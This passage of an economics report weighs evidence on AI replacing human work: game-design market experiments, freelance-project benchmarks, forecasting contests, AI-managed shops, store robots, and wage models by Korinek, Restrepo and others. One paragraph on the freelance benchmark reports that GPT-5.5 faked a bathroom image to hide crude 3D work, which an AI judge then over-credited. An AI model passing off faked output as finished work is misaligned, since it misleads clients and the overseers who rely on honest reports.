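A slow start also wouldn't prove that the change will stay slow. Suppose the packer, whose work was worth $200 a day and whose living costs were $80, competes with a machine that costs $250 a day and halves in price every year. In the first year the depot has no reason to buy the machine, and the packer's wage doesn't change. In the second year the machine costs $125, which caps the wage, and in the third it costs $62.50, which is less than the packer needs to live on. The depot's payroll for the first year would show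 no effect of automation, but it would look the same if the machine's price were going to stop falling at $210, which is still more than the packer's work is worth.

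## Tests of machines in the work that decides whether an organisation succeeds

Researchers can test whether a machine would do a job better than a person, which payroll records don't show, by giving both the same work and comparing the results. The tests most relevant to the wider argument cover the work that puts one organisation ahead of another: designing what customers want, forecasting, doing research, and managing day-to-day business.

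### A market for computer games

An AI agent can write the code for a computer game, but somebody has to decide what would make the game fun. Many people who expect AI to take over routine work think humans will keep an advantage in this kind of taste. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this idea in *Creative destruction*, using an experimental market with 1,025 American participants from the online research platform Prolific.

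In the first study, 296 amateurs each designed three games with an AI coding agent. They began with a plain black-and-white game, such as a paddle that bounces a ball, and sent the agent three messages asking for changes, trying out the game before each one. For the AI's own games, the researchers asked a language model to describe a redesign of the same kind of basic game in one short paragraph, then gave the paragraph to the same coding agent. The model couldn't test the result or ask for changes, so the people had more chances to improve their games.

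The participants then became buyers. Each tried up to four games and stated the most they would pay to play each one for at least a minute instead of the basic version. The computer then drew a random price of up to $1. If a buyer's maximum was above that price, they paid the price and played the new game. Otherwise, they played the basic one. Buyers gained nothing by misstating their maximum, because it determined whether they bought the game but not what they paid. Designers earned the maximum the buyer stated, so they had a reason to please buyers.

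On average, buyers would pay $0.47 for a game that the AI had designed alone and $0.37 for one designed by an amateur. The game was worth about a fifth less when an amateur directed the coding agent than when the agent worked from one paragraph written by a language model. An employer choosing between the two would have no reason to pay the amateur for the design.

Professionals' games also did worse than the AI's. In the second study, 180 people with creative jobs designed games, which 549 new buyers judged in the third. Buyers valued these games 0.16 standard deviations below the AI's, a smaller gap than the 0.31 for amateurs' games in the first study. They also rated the AI's games as more fun, more creative and more polished. But only 51 of the professionals worked in video games, and the rest were graphic designers and content creators.

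The average person did not beat the AI, and Conlon and Schwardmann looked for a gifted few who did but found no sign of them. Even near the top of the range, the AI's games were ahead, although some of these differences are within the margin of error. One possible reason for the AI's lead is that it produces ideas with so little effort. Amateurs wrote an average of 60 words of instructions per game and professionals 89, while the language model wrote 235.

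Amateur designers had predicted that the AI's game would be worth 9 cents less to buyers than their own, and professionals had predicted 17 cents less. On average, they changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before they saw the game. People who had watched the AI at work later made games that buyers found more fun and more creative, but buyers still valued these games less than the AI's.

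A preference for human work could protect some wages even where machines make better products, so the researchers told some buyers whether a human or an AI had designed each game. This made no clear difference. Across all the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents among buyers who didn't know and 6.0 cents among those who did. Telling buyers that the human designer would get the money didn't help either. In the first study alone, the lead shrank from 11.8 cents to 7.5 when buyers knew who the designer was. That drop could easily be chance, but the experiment can't rule out a modest preference for human work.

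The market was also very small. The games were simple, people played them for about a minute, and the buyers were online participants spending sums of less than a dollar. A commercial studio may work on a game for years and needs people to keep playing and tell their friends. All 297 of the AI's games came from the same instruction. A buyer who sees four games won't notice if they resemble hundreds of others, but players across a whole market might get bored. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their results to apply to ordinary creative jobs, but are less sure about music or books, where a few stars earn most of the money.

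### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on larger pieces of creative and technical work. According to The Decoder, its 240 real projects, which include animated adverts, floor plans and web apps, come from 358 freelancers and are worth $144,000 in total. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese technology publication 新智元. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept it.

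When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some outlets give an earlier figure of 16.1%, which covered only 218 projects because American export controls had interrupted the test. Part of the improvement came from better tools. The Center now has a second agent review each piece of work, and the first agent revises it until the reviewer finds no more problems or the budget runs out.

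Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, which doesn't yet make it cheaper than a freelancer in every case. The average project is worth $600, and the Center let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. If it spent the full $150 each time, each acceptable project would cost about $950, because the client would also pay for the failures. At $150 per attempt, it would have to succeed a quarter of the time to match the freelancer's price, and somebody would still have to check its work.

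A client could do better by giving the AI only the projects it is good at, but these are hard to identify. The success rate did not fall as projects got longer, so choosing short ones would not help. AI can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it still cannot transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person does quickly.

Checking the work also takes skill. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture looked good, and a client would have had to open the 3D model to see that it was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to agree with human judges on older AI models. When the judge assessed GPT-5.5, it accepted 17.9% of the projects, while people accepted 6.3%. So AI ratings of AI work can exaggerate progress, even if they were accurate for earlier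 models.

Clients still hire freelancers, but the mix of work is changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours.

### Forecasting

Companies rely on forecasts when they decide how much stock to order or whether to build a factory. The website Metaculus runs contests in which people and machines estimate how likely future events are. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in its Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

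A comparison of whole teams is better evidence than a single contest, which luck can help decide. Metaculus compared teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

If a forecasting bot is as accurate as a professional, an employer will choose between them mainly on price, and the bot can update thousands of forecasts overnight. But the questions in forecasting contests are already written and come with a deadline and a rule for settling the answer. Suppose the council plans to close a road near a supermarket, which will lose customers as a result. A bot may accurately estimate when the road will close, but somebody first has to realise that the road is worth asking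 about, and then decide what to do with the answer.

### Research inside AI companies

AI companies depend on their research, and they have been trying to automate it. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of new models, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

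These percentages cover tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't mean that agents do nearly half of OpenAI's research. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $550,000 over 230 working days. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower, but the spending makes more sense as a way to get more work out of highly paid researchers than as a way to save on their pay.

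In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, which could have the same weakness as the automated judge of freelance work, but an error as large as that judge's would not explain the rise.

In October, Google DeepMind said that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But by late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

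The companies' figures are easier to reconcile than they look, because automating part of a process speeds up the whole by less than one might expect. If AI instantly does 26% of the work in a 100-day research project and the rest takes as long as before, the project still takes 74 days. The gain is smaller if people have to check the AI's work or wait for computing capacity to run the experiments.

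Agents also seem to be better at carrying out research than at judging what it has established. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since July. But open-ended research has no known answers to check against, so an agent can run every experiment correctly and still draw a conclusion that the experiments don't support.

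### Shops with an AI manager

Running a business combines many kinds of work, and customers, suppliers and staff react to each decision. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an early test in which a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and better tools later made the shop profitable, though customers could still manipulate the AI.

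Andon Labs, the safety start-up that had worked with Anthropic on the shop, then began running businesses from proper premises. In these businesses, a lead agent acts as chief executive and assigns purchasing, logistics and customer messages to other agents (Fortune, 2026). People do the physical work. When one business needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened the CVs, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offers.

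The San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened in the spring of 2026. Stan (2026) writes in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff.

Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate report that $60,000 was left by September and that the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Any new shop has opening costs, so the $40,000 drop isn't very alarming. The low revenue is a worse sign, because it didn't cover the cost of the AI manager, let alone stock and wages. SFGate's reporter found an odd mix of gifts on sale and no other customers on a sunny afternoon.

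A clerk at the store told IEEE Spectrum it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside Luna, an AI with a checklist. Luna kept track of deliveries and dealt with suppliers, but it repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked the clerk to pick it up. He sometimes ignored its instructions to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and liked its flexibility about time off.

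In August Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and it made the recommendation only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner.

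Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has had similar trouble. Its manager, an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini, did well at first. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged the electricity, the internet connection and a permit for outdoor seating. But on some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the ordering deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs thinks Mona made these mistakes because the model could process only a limited amount of text at once and no longer had access to records of earlier orders.

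In its first weeks, a Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Seven months after opening, it still wasn't making a profit. On most days it had fewer than ten purchases, and on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

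A fair test would give a human manager the same budget and a similar shop. Andon Labs has not done this, and plenty of new cafés lose money under human managers. The trials are good evidence that these agents were not ready to run a shop alone, but weak evidence of how much worse they were than human managers. More trials may follow, because the company began offering its software in September to others who want an AI to run their organisation.

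### Robots behind the counter

Luna and Mona left the physical work to people. On November 2 and 3, 2026, six humanoid robots from the Chinese company AgiBot tried to do that work in a Shanghai convenience store that stayed open to customers for 24 hours. The robots completed 1,730 tasks, according to Tech Times UK's *Even Robots Can Get Fired* (2026).

| Task | Number completed |
|---|---|
| Greeting customers | 683 |
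| Fetching and delivering items | 369 |
| Inspecting and restocking shelves | 277 |
| Making coffee | 147 |
| Preparing hot food | 126 |
| Cleaning tables | 128 |

The total is less impressive than it sounds, because two fifths of the tasks were greetings. Without them, each robot completed about seven tasks an hour. The robots may have spent much of the night waiting for customers, so this rate doesn't measure their top speed, and it's hard to tell from it how many shop workers they could replace.

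Four of the robots passed the final assessment. The cleaning robot failed because it came across an overflowing bin, left its route, went outside and didn't return. The robot that patrolled the shelves failed because it couldn't restock them as fast as customers emptied them. A human employee would have found both problems ordinary. Amazon's warehouse robots avoid many such surprises because Amazon designed the warehouses for them. A shop can only partly do the same, because customers walk around in it.

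### From a task to an organisation

In most of these tests, people did part of the work before the machine started. Conlon and Schwardmann chose the basic games, found the buyers and collected the money. In the Remote Labor Index, a client had already written the brief. Luna had to decide for itself what kind of shop the neighbourhood wanted, and it seems to have got that wrong. An agent can order, price and display candles well and still fail because few people want to buy them.

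Mistakes also add up over time. A café manager who makes 20 decisions a day and gets 99% of them right makes a mistake about every five days. Ordering bread too late, for example, does little harm if the manager notices, sends someone to the bakery and orders earlier next time, but a lot if the manager has no record of the mistake and repeats it every week. Running an organisation therefore depends heavily on memory and on catching one's own errors, neither of which matters much in a test that lasts an hour.

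An organisation's success also depends on what its rivals do. A studio that has AI design its games may gain on the others, but the model gives no studio an advantage if they all use it. Customers then get better games, and the most successful studio is the one with something else its rivals lack. That could be an unusually good human designer, but it could also be money, customer data or a famous name. A studio that refused to use the model might still fall behind, which would pressure managers to hand over decisions they would rather keep.

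The gap between people and machines has closed fastest in forecasting.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters' lead over bots | 20 points (spring 2025) | 0.26 points (summer 2026) |
| Two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| Freelance projects that AI completed acceptably | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

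The freelance score has grown by a larger multiple than the research score, but it started much lower, and people are still ahead on five projects out of six. Forecasting may have improved first because every question eventually has a known answer, so developers can score their bots and see what works. Running a shop gives them far less feedback, since it may take months to find out that the location or the stock was a poor choice.

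Machines have also improved least this year at running a shop. Mona was losing money in May and had still not made a profit in November. But Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's strongest model. On freelance work, Fable 5 scored nearly four times as high as the best model of a few months earlier, so a stronger model might well run a shop better. It would probably also cost more to run, and a café with fewer than ten purchases a day already can't afford its current manager.

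## What economic models say about wages when machines can do every task

Economists use models to work out what people would earn if machines did every task as well as people do, because employment records can't show this. They make assumptions about what machines can do and how firms combine them with people and other resources, then calculate what competing employers would pay. When two models produce opposite results, it is usually because their assumptions differ.

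### Machines that replace workers one for one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do all the economically valuable work that people can do. Korinek models an economy with AGI and capable robots by adding machine workers to human ones. A simple version is:

Y = K^a × (L + M)^(1 − a)

Y is output, L is the number of human workers, and M is the number of machine workers, each of which does the work of one person. K is all other capital, such as buildings, vehicles and power lines. The exponent a is between 0 and 1, and output depends more on K when a is higher.

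In a competitive market the wage equals the marginal product of labour. Differentiating Y with respect to L gives:

wage = (1 − a) × (K ÷ (L + M))^a

The labour share is the wage times L, divided by Y. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves:

labour share = (1 − a) × L ÷ (L + M)

The table shows the results for an economy of 100 people in which a is 0.4.

| Other capital (K) | Machine workers (M) | Output | Wage | Labour share |
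|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 100 | 900 | 398 | 0.24 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 0.60 | 6% |
| 2,000 | 900 | 1,320 | 0.79 | 6% |

Adding 900 machine workers quadruples output but cuts the wage by 60%, because ten workers now share the equipment that one used to have. If equipment (K) also grows tenfold, each worker has as much as before and the wage returns to 0.60. With 2,000 units of K, people earn more than they did before the mach workers were added. The labour share is 6% in all three cases, because only one worker in ten is human.

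In this model, the wage depends on how much other capital there is for each worker, whether human or machine, while the labour share depends on the fraction of workers that are human.

Investors would have a good reason to build more K, because each unit earns 1.59 in the second row, about four times the 0.40 it earned before the machines came. *Robot arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) shows that average wages rise with new technology if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have been. But if K includes a lot of things that people can't produce, such as land, the wage may never fully recover.

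The effect on wages also depends on what kind of capital investors add. Acemoglu (2024) explains in *Capital and Wages* that under competition and constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output), more capital always raises wages if it doesn't change the techniques firms use. In the example, extra K meets this condition and raises the wage, but extra M lowers it because M changes the technique by letting a depot run without people.

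The assumption that machines substitute one-for-one for workers is extreme. Economists measure how easily firms can swap two inputs by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of the inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. It is infinite for perfect substitutes. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy in which more AI lowers the labour share if the elasticity between labour and AI is above 1, but lowers the wage only if it is above about 3. Existing estimates are below the higher threshold, which suggests that AI will raise wages while shrinking labour's share. But those estimates are based on existing machines, and AGI would be a much closer substitute for people.

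A falling labour share may already have helped American workers. The average wage equals the labour share times output per worker, so automation raises the average wage if the rise in output per worker more than offsets the fall in the share. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, attribute about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. They also estimate that a further fall would raise average wages in all 12 rich countries they studied.

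These estimates are fragile. Autor and Kausik assume competitive markets, and they acknowledge that if labor's share fell because firms gained market power, the fall would have lowered wages. Their formula also contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which is positive if they count capital in dollars but negative in thousands of dollars, so the size of the effect depends partly on the choice of units.

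### An automation frontier

In the first example the machines arrive all at once, but in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) they take over tasks gradually. The model divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity, interpreted as the compute (computing capacity) a machine needs for each one. Adding up a column of figures takes hardly any compute, while walking over rough ground takes a great deal, even though people find it easy.

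An automation frontier moves up this ranking of tasks at a steady exponential pace. Capital or people can do the tasks below the frontier, and only people can do those above it. The tasks are complements, meaning more of one is a poor replacement for another. For example, a warehouse gains little from faster picking if nobody can pack the goods.

Suppose the economy has ten units of capital for every worker. When machines can do half of the tasks, firms spread all the capital over that half and all the workers over the other half. An automated task then gets ten units of capital for each worker that a human task gets. Labour is scarcer than capital, so a worker earns more than a unit of capital.

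As machines become able to do more tasks, firms spread the capital more thinly and workers crowd into the remaining tasks. When machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, about 91%, each automated task has as many units of capital as each remaining task has workers. Beyond that point, some people have to do tasks that machines can also do. One unit of capital does the work of one person on those tasks, so competition forces these workers' pay down to what a unit of capital earns, and every other worker's pay falls with it.

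Wages rise before they fall because automation has two effects. It lets firms use plentiful capital instead of scarce labour, which raises output and makes the remaining human work more valuable. But it also pushes people into those remaining tasks, where each extra worker adds less. The second effect gets stronger as fewer tasks remain. In one illustration with ten units of capital per worker, wages climb until machines can do about 83% of the tasks, then fall about 85% by the time machines can do 91%, even though only people can do the rest.

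That illustration holds the amount of capital fixed. Automation also raises the return on capital, so people save more and build more capital, which supports wages. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and capital accumulation, and simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | How fast machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks a year, without end | Rise about as fast as output, at roughly 2% a year |
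| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, but never all | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The two AGI scenarios assume that the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit, so machines can eventually do all of them. In the baseline scenario, output then grows by 18% a year, but the wage stops growing. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage settles nearly two thirds below its initial level. No amount of saving prevents this, because there are no human-only tasks left for extra capital to make more valuable.

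The other two scenarios assume that the complexity of tasks has no upper limit, so some tasks always need people. Whether wages keep rising then depends on how fast automation proceeds. With the same illustrative values, wages grow by 2% a year if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Faster automation raises wage growth up to a rate of 9% a year. Beyond that, capital accumulates too slowly to keep up and wage growth slows. Above 18%, wages eventually collapse, even though there are still tasks that only people can do.

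The case for an upper limit is that a human brain has finite computing capacity, so a large enough computer should be able to match whatever it does. People who doubt the limit can point to the new kinds of work that have appeared throughout history, such as the job titles Autor and colleagues traced. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine old tasks. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, sets a goal, writes a text, and reads and judges the result, all of which people did long before such systems existed.

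High wages may also make the automation frontier advance faster. In the model, the frontier's pace doesn't depend on wages, but Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, notes that expensive human work gives companies a reason to automate it. If they respond to that incentive, people's economic position could worsen even when task complexity has no limit.

Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. In one, 10% of income goes to the owners of a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals. Wages then peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce. In the other, machines also automate research, and the resulting technical progress raises all wages, including those of workers who earn no more than machines. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two extensions, so the model doesn't establish which effect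 would be larger.

In the model's baseline AGI scenario, a government able to slow automation would start doing so in year 14, and wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all the output it could have produced.

### Wages that follow the cost of compute

Korinek and Suh focus on the transition to full automation. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, works out where wages settle afterwards. The paper's two main assumptions are that a finite amount of compute can eventually copy any kind of human work, with machinery to do the physical part, and that the total supply of compute grows without limit.

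Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. An economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, advancing science, delivering goods and keeping order. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests that hospitality, the arts, customer support and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

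In the long run, machines do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, meaning work the economy needs in order to keep growing. Suppose only people generated electricity. As growing compute expanded the rest of the economy, electricity would become scarcer and more expensive until it was worth using compute to generate it, no matter how much compute that took. Some supplementary work, which growth does not depend on, may stay entirely human because its price never rises enough to justify automating it.

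Once compute can expand every bottleneck, people are no longer essential to growth, and a worker is worth the compute they save. If all work is bottleneck work, output is:

output = A × (Q + compute needed to copy all the workers)

If doing a day of someone's work takes 50 units of compute, and each unit can produce $2 of output, then hiring that person frees compute that can produce $100 of output elsewhere. Competing employers will therefore pay the person $100 a day and no more.

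An economy with 100 such workers and 10,000 units of compute produces $30,000 a day, of which the workers get $10,000, or a third. If compute grows to a million units, output rises to $2.01 million. The workers still get $10,000, which is now 0.5% of output. Their pay no longer grows with the economy, so the labour share tends to zero as compute increases.

People keep supplementary jobs only while their pay is below the cost of the compute that could do the same work. If a hotel receptionist's pay rose above that cost, the hotel would use the compute instead. In the model, neither kind of work is guaranteed to pay enough to live on.

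*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) finds the same wage ceiling, the cost of one machine, for a worker whose abilities exactly match the AI's. A worker who is less competent but better at coordinating others can earn more. In one simulation, as the AI becomes more competent, human coordinators move into teams of AI workers and keep their jobs at lower wages, while more competent people who are worse at coordinating lose their jobs.

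Restrepo's figures can be used to estimate roughly how far away a labour share near zero might be. He puts the world's peak computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have between 80,000 and 8 million times as much capacity as all today's computers. If copying people's work took as much compute as their brains have, the world's compute would have to grow by that factor before the labour share fell even to half. But AI may need far less compute than a brain to do the same work, in which case the share would fall sooner.

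### Why average wages might still rise

Restrepo also concludes that average wages would be at least as high as before AI. Suppose one worker in every hundred, drawn from all occupations, moved to a region without AI and worked as before. With constant returns to scale, they would each produce as much as they used to. If the average wage in the AI economy were lower than that, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already allocates workers to maximize output, so the average wage can't be lower.

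This argument does not apply to the first example, in which machine workers cut the wage from 0.60 to 0.24, because that example includes another scarce resource, K. People who left the AI economy to work in the old way would have to take some K with them, but it has become too valuable there to let go. Restrepo accepts that the argument about wages fails in such cases, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of resources such as land and energy.

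His weaker result, that wages and the income from all other scarce resources can't fall when combined, still holds. In the example, this combined income rises from 100 to 183, but the owners of K get 159 of it, so a worker who owns no K is still much worse off.

Some workers can also suffer large losses while average wages rise. If algorithms are ready but compute is scarce, automation spreads gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, each breakthrough can automate a task almost immediately. Suppose surgeons earn $1,000 a day while only they can operate, until a new system can do a day's surgery with $300 of compute. If surgeons have no better-paid work to move to, their pay drops to $300 a day.

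Wages may keep growing if AI also does scientific research. In that version of the model, better technology makes each unit of compute produce more, which raises the value of the compute that a worker saves. If compute grew by 20% a year and technology improved by 10% a year as a result, wages would grow by about 10% a year but fall further and further behind output, which would grow by about 30%.

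### Objections to Restrepo's model

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), responding to Restrepo in *Discussion*, accept much of his framework but doubt that workers would benefit. Restrepo's wage result compares full automation with an economy that has no compute, but the present economy has already automated a good deal, so moving from partial to full automation could lower wages even if moving from none to full would raise them. They point out that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. They also worry that the owners of AI could gain so much political power that workers no longer received their marginal product.

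Another objection is that the model assumes constant returns to scale. Doubling compute and labour won't double output if production also needs rare minerals. Richer people also spend a larger share of their income on things like health care, education and entertainment, whereas the assumption implies that people would keep buying goods in the same proportions as they got richer. If people continue to do much of the work in those areas, demand for labour could stay higher than the model implies, at least until machines can do that work more cheaply.

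The definition of AGI may also be too strict. Compute can hardly replace an athlete, since spectators partly value the human effort. But Thompson and colleagues don't think such exceptions would keep the labour share from falling, because AI would only have to do enough tasks for output to grow without limit. Sport could stay human while making up an ever smaller part of the economy.

Thompson and colleagues' most practical objection is that Restrepo takes the growth of compute for granted. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Better algorithms have more than made up for this so far. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, which is equivalent to roughly tripling compute every year. Thompson and colleagues expect algorithms to reach limits too.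 They also cite an estimate that people will remain cheaper for decades at many tasks computer vision can already do, even if the cost of computer vision halves every year.

If compute grows more slowly, wages and the labour share take longer to reach the levels Restrepo calculates, but if compute stops growing, the labour share stops falling.

### Work that machines never take over

Restrepo's result depends on the assumption that compute can copy every kind of essential work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) drops that assumption for some physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that moving around and handling objects, which people find easy, takes far more computation than reasoning, which they find hard.

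Bara combines cognitive and physical work in the same kind of formula as the first example and gives physical work an exponent of β. If some essential physical work remains impossible to automate, the labour share settles at β instead of falling to zero. People in those jobs then get a constant fraction of growing output, so their wages grow with it.

In a worked example, β is 0.5, and an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute to copy as an hour of cognitive work. Compute grows by about 22% a year. Machines take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years, and the labour share drops from 100% to 50%. It stays there for about 80 years, until there is enough compute for the physical work too, and then falls to zero. If compute doubled every year instead, people would keep the physical work for only about 27 years.

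Restrepo's model already lets costs differ between types of work, although Bara describes this as the change. The labour share stays positive forever because of the assumption that either some work is impossible to automate at any cost or compute stops growing. The 50% is not a forecast, because this type of formula fixes each kind of work's share of income in advance.

If the tasks are harder to substitute for one another, a small amount of human work can have a much larger effect. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats every task as a potential weak link that limits total output. In this model, even infinite productivity in the cognitive work that now earns about a third of American income would raise output by only about 18%. Growth accelerates sharply only when machines have taken over the last weak links.

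If 3% of tasks always need people, the labour share in this model eventually rises to 100%, because machines make the other 97% so cheap that people spend almost nothing on them. Something similar has already happened with computers, which do an enormous amount of work. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that households spend many times more on restaurant meals than on computers and software. A desktop computer also gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but the user isn't 100 million times more productive (Jones, 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*).

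If machines can do the last 3% of tasks too, the labour share falls to zero instead of rising to 100%. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that may stay human for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, but the 100% share requires the last 3% to stay human forever.

Their numbers are preliminary. They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, but this minimum drops to 0.1 points if the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate.

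### Which assumptions can be observed

Economists can already measure some of the assumptions behind these results, but not the ones that matter most in the long run.

| Assumptions | Wages | Labour share | Can anyone observe the main assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace people one for one, and other capital stays fixed | Fall | Falls | Yes, from investment and the return on capital |
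| The same, but other capital keeps up | Recover | Falls just as far | Yes, in the same way |
| Machines are imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity between 1 and about 3 | Rise | Falls | Partly, from machines already in use |
| Task complexity has an upper limit (Korinek and Suh) | Rise, then collapse | Falls towards zero | Not until machines reach the limit |
| Complexity has no limit, and automation is slow enough | Keep rising | Stays positive | The speed partly, the missing limit never |
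| Compute can copy all work and grows without limit (Restrepo) | Settle at the cost of that compute | Tends to zero | The cost of copying a task, but not endless growth |
| Some essential physical work always needs people (Bara) | Rise with output | Stays at a fixed level | Only a failure of the assumption |
| The same, but tasks are very hard to substitute (Jones and Tonetti) | Keep rising | Tends to 100% | Only a failure of the assumption |

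The cost of having a machine do a job is one of the more useful things to track. The comparison of robot patrol costs with guards' wages is an early example, and tests like the Remote Labor Index can make the same comparison for office work if they count the cost of failed attempts. If the machine's cost falls below the wage in one job after another, and displaced workers can't find better-paid work elsewhere, wages should start to fall with that cost. Investment statistics can then show whether other capital is growing fast enough to support wages.

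Nobody can confirm in advance that a task will always need a person. A robot that rewires old buildings cheaply would prove that electricians' work wasn't permanently safe from automation, but twenty years without such a robot would leave the question open. Slow progress on a difficult task likewise can't show whether complexity has an upper limit, because progress could be slow whether the limit is distant or doesn't exist.

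Economists may be unable to tell from growth figures for a long time whether machines will eventually do every task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if automation continues at its historical pace, growth and income follow almost identical paths over the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over all tasks or leave 3% to people. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, the paths separate much sooner. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 under full automation, but stays finite if a few tasks remain that only people can do.

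## Whether comparative advantage and demand for human work protect wages

Some writers accept that machines may one day do every task better than people, but still expect most people to have well-paid jobs. They argue that there will always be more valuable uses for machines than replacing everybody, and that customers will keep paying for some work because a person does it.

### The optimists' case

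In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, 2024; republished with clarifications in 2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith argues from comparative advantage. AI needs compute, and the supply is limited at any given time. In his example, AI using a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. But with the same compute, AI could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. Using the compute on the patient would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient.

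Smith adds that a society made rich by AI could pay people well. If output per person reached $10 million a year, a $300 haircut would seem cheap. He calls this outcome possible, perhaps likely, but not guaranteed.

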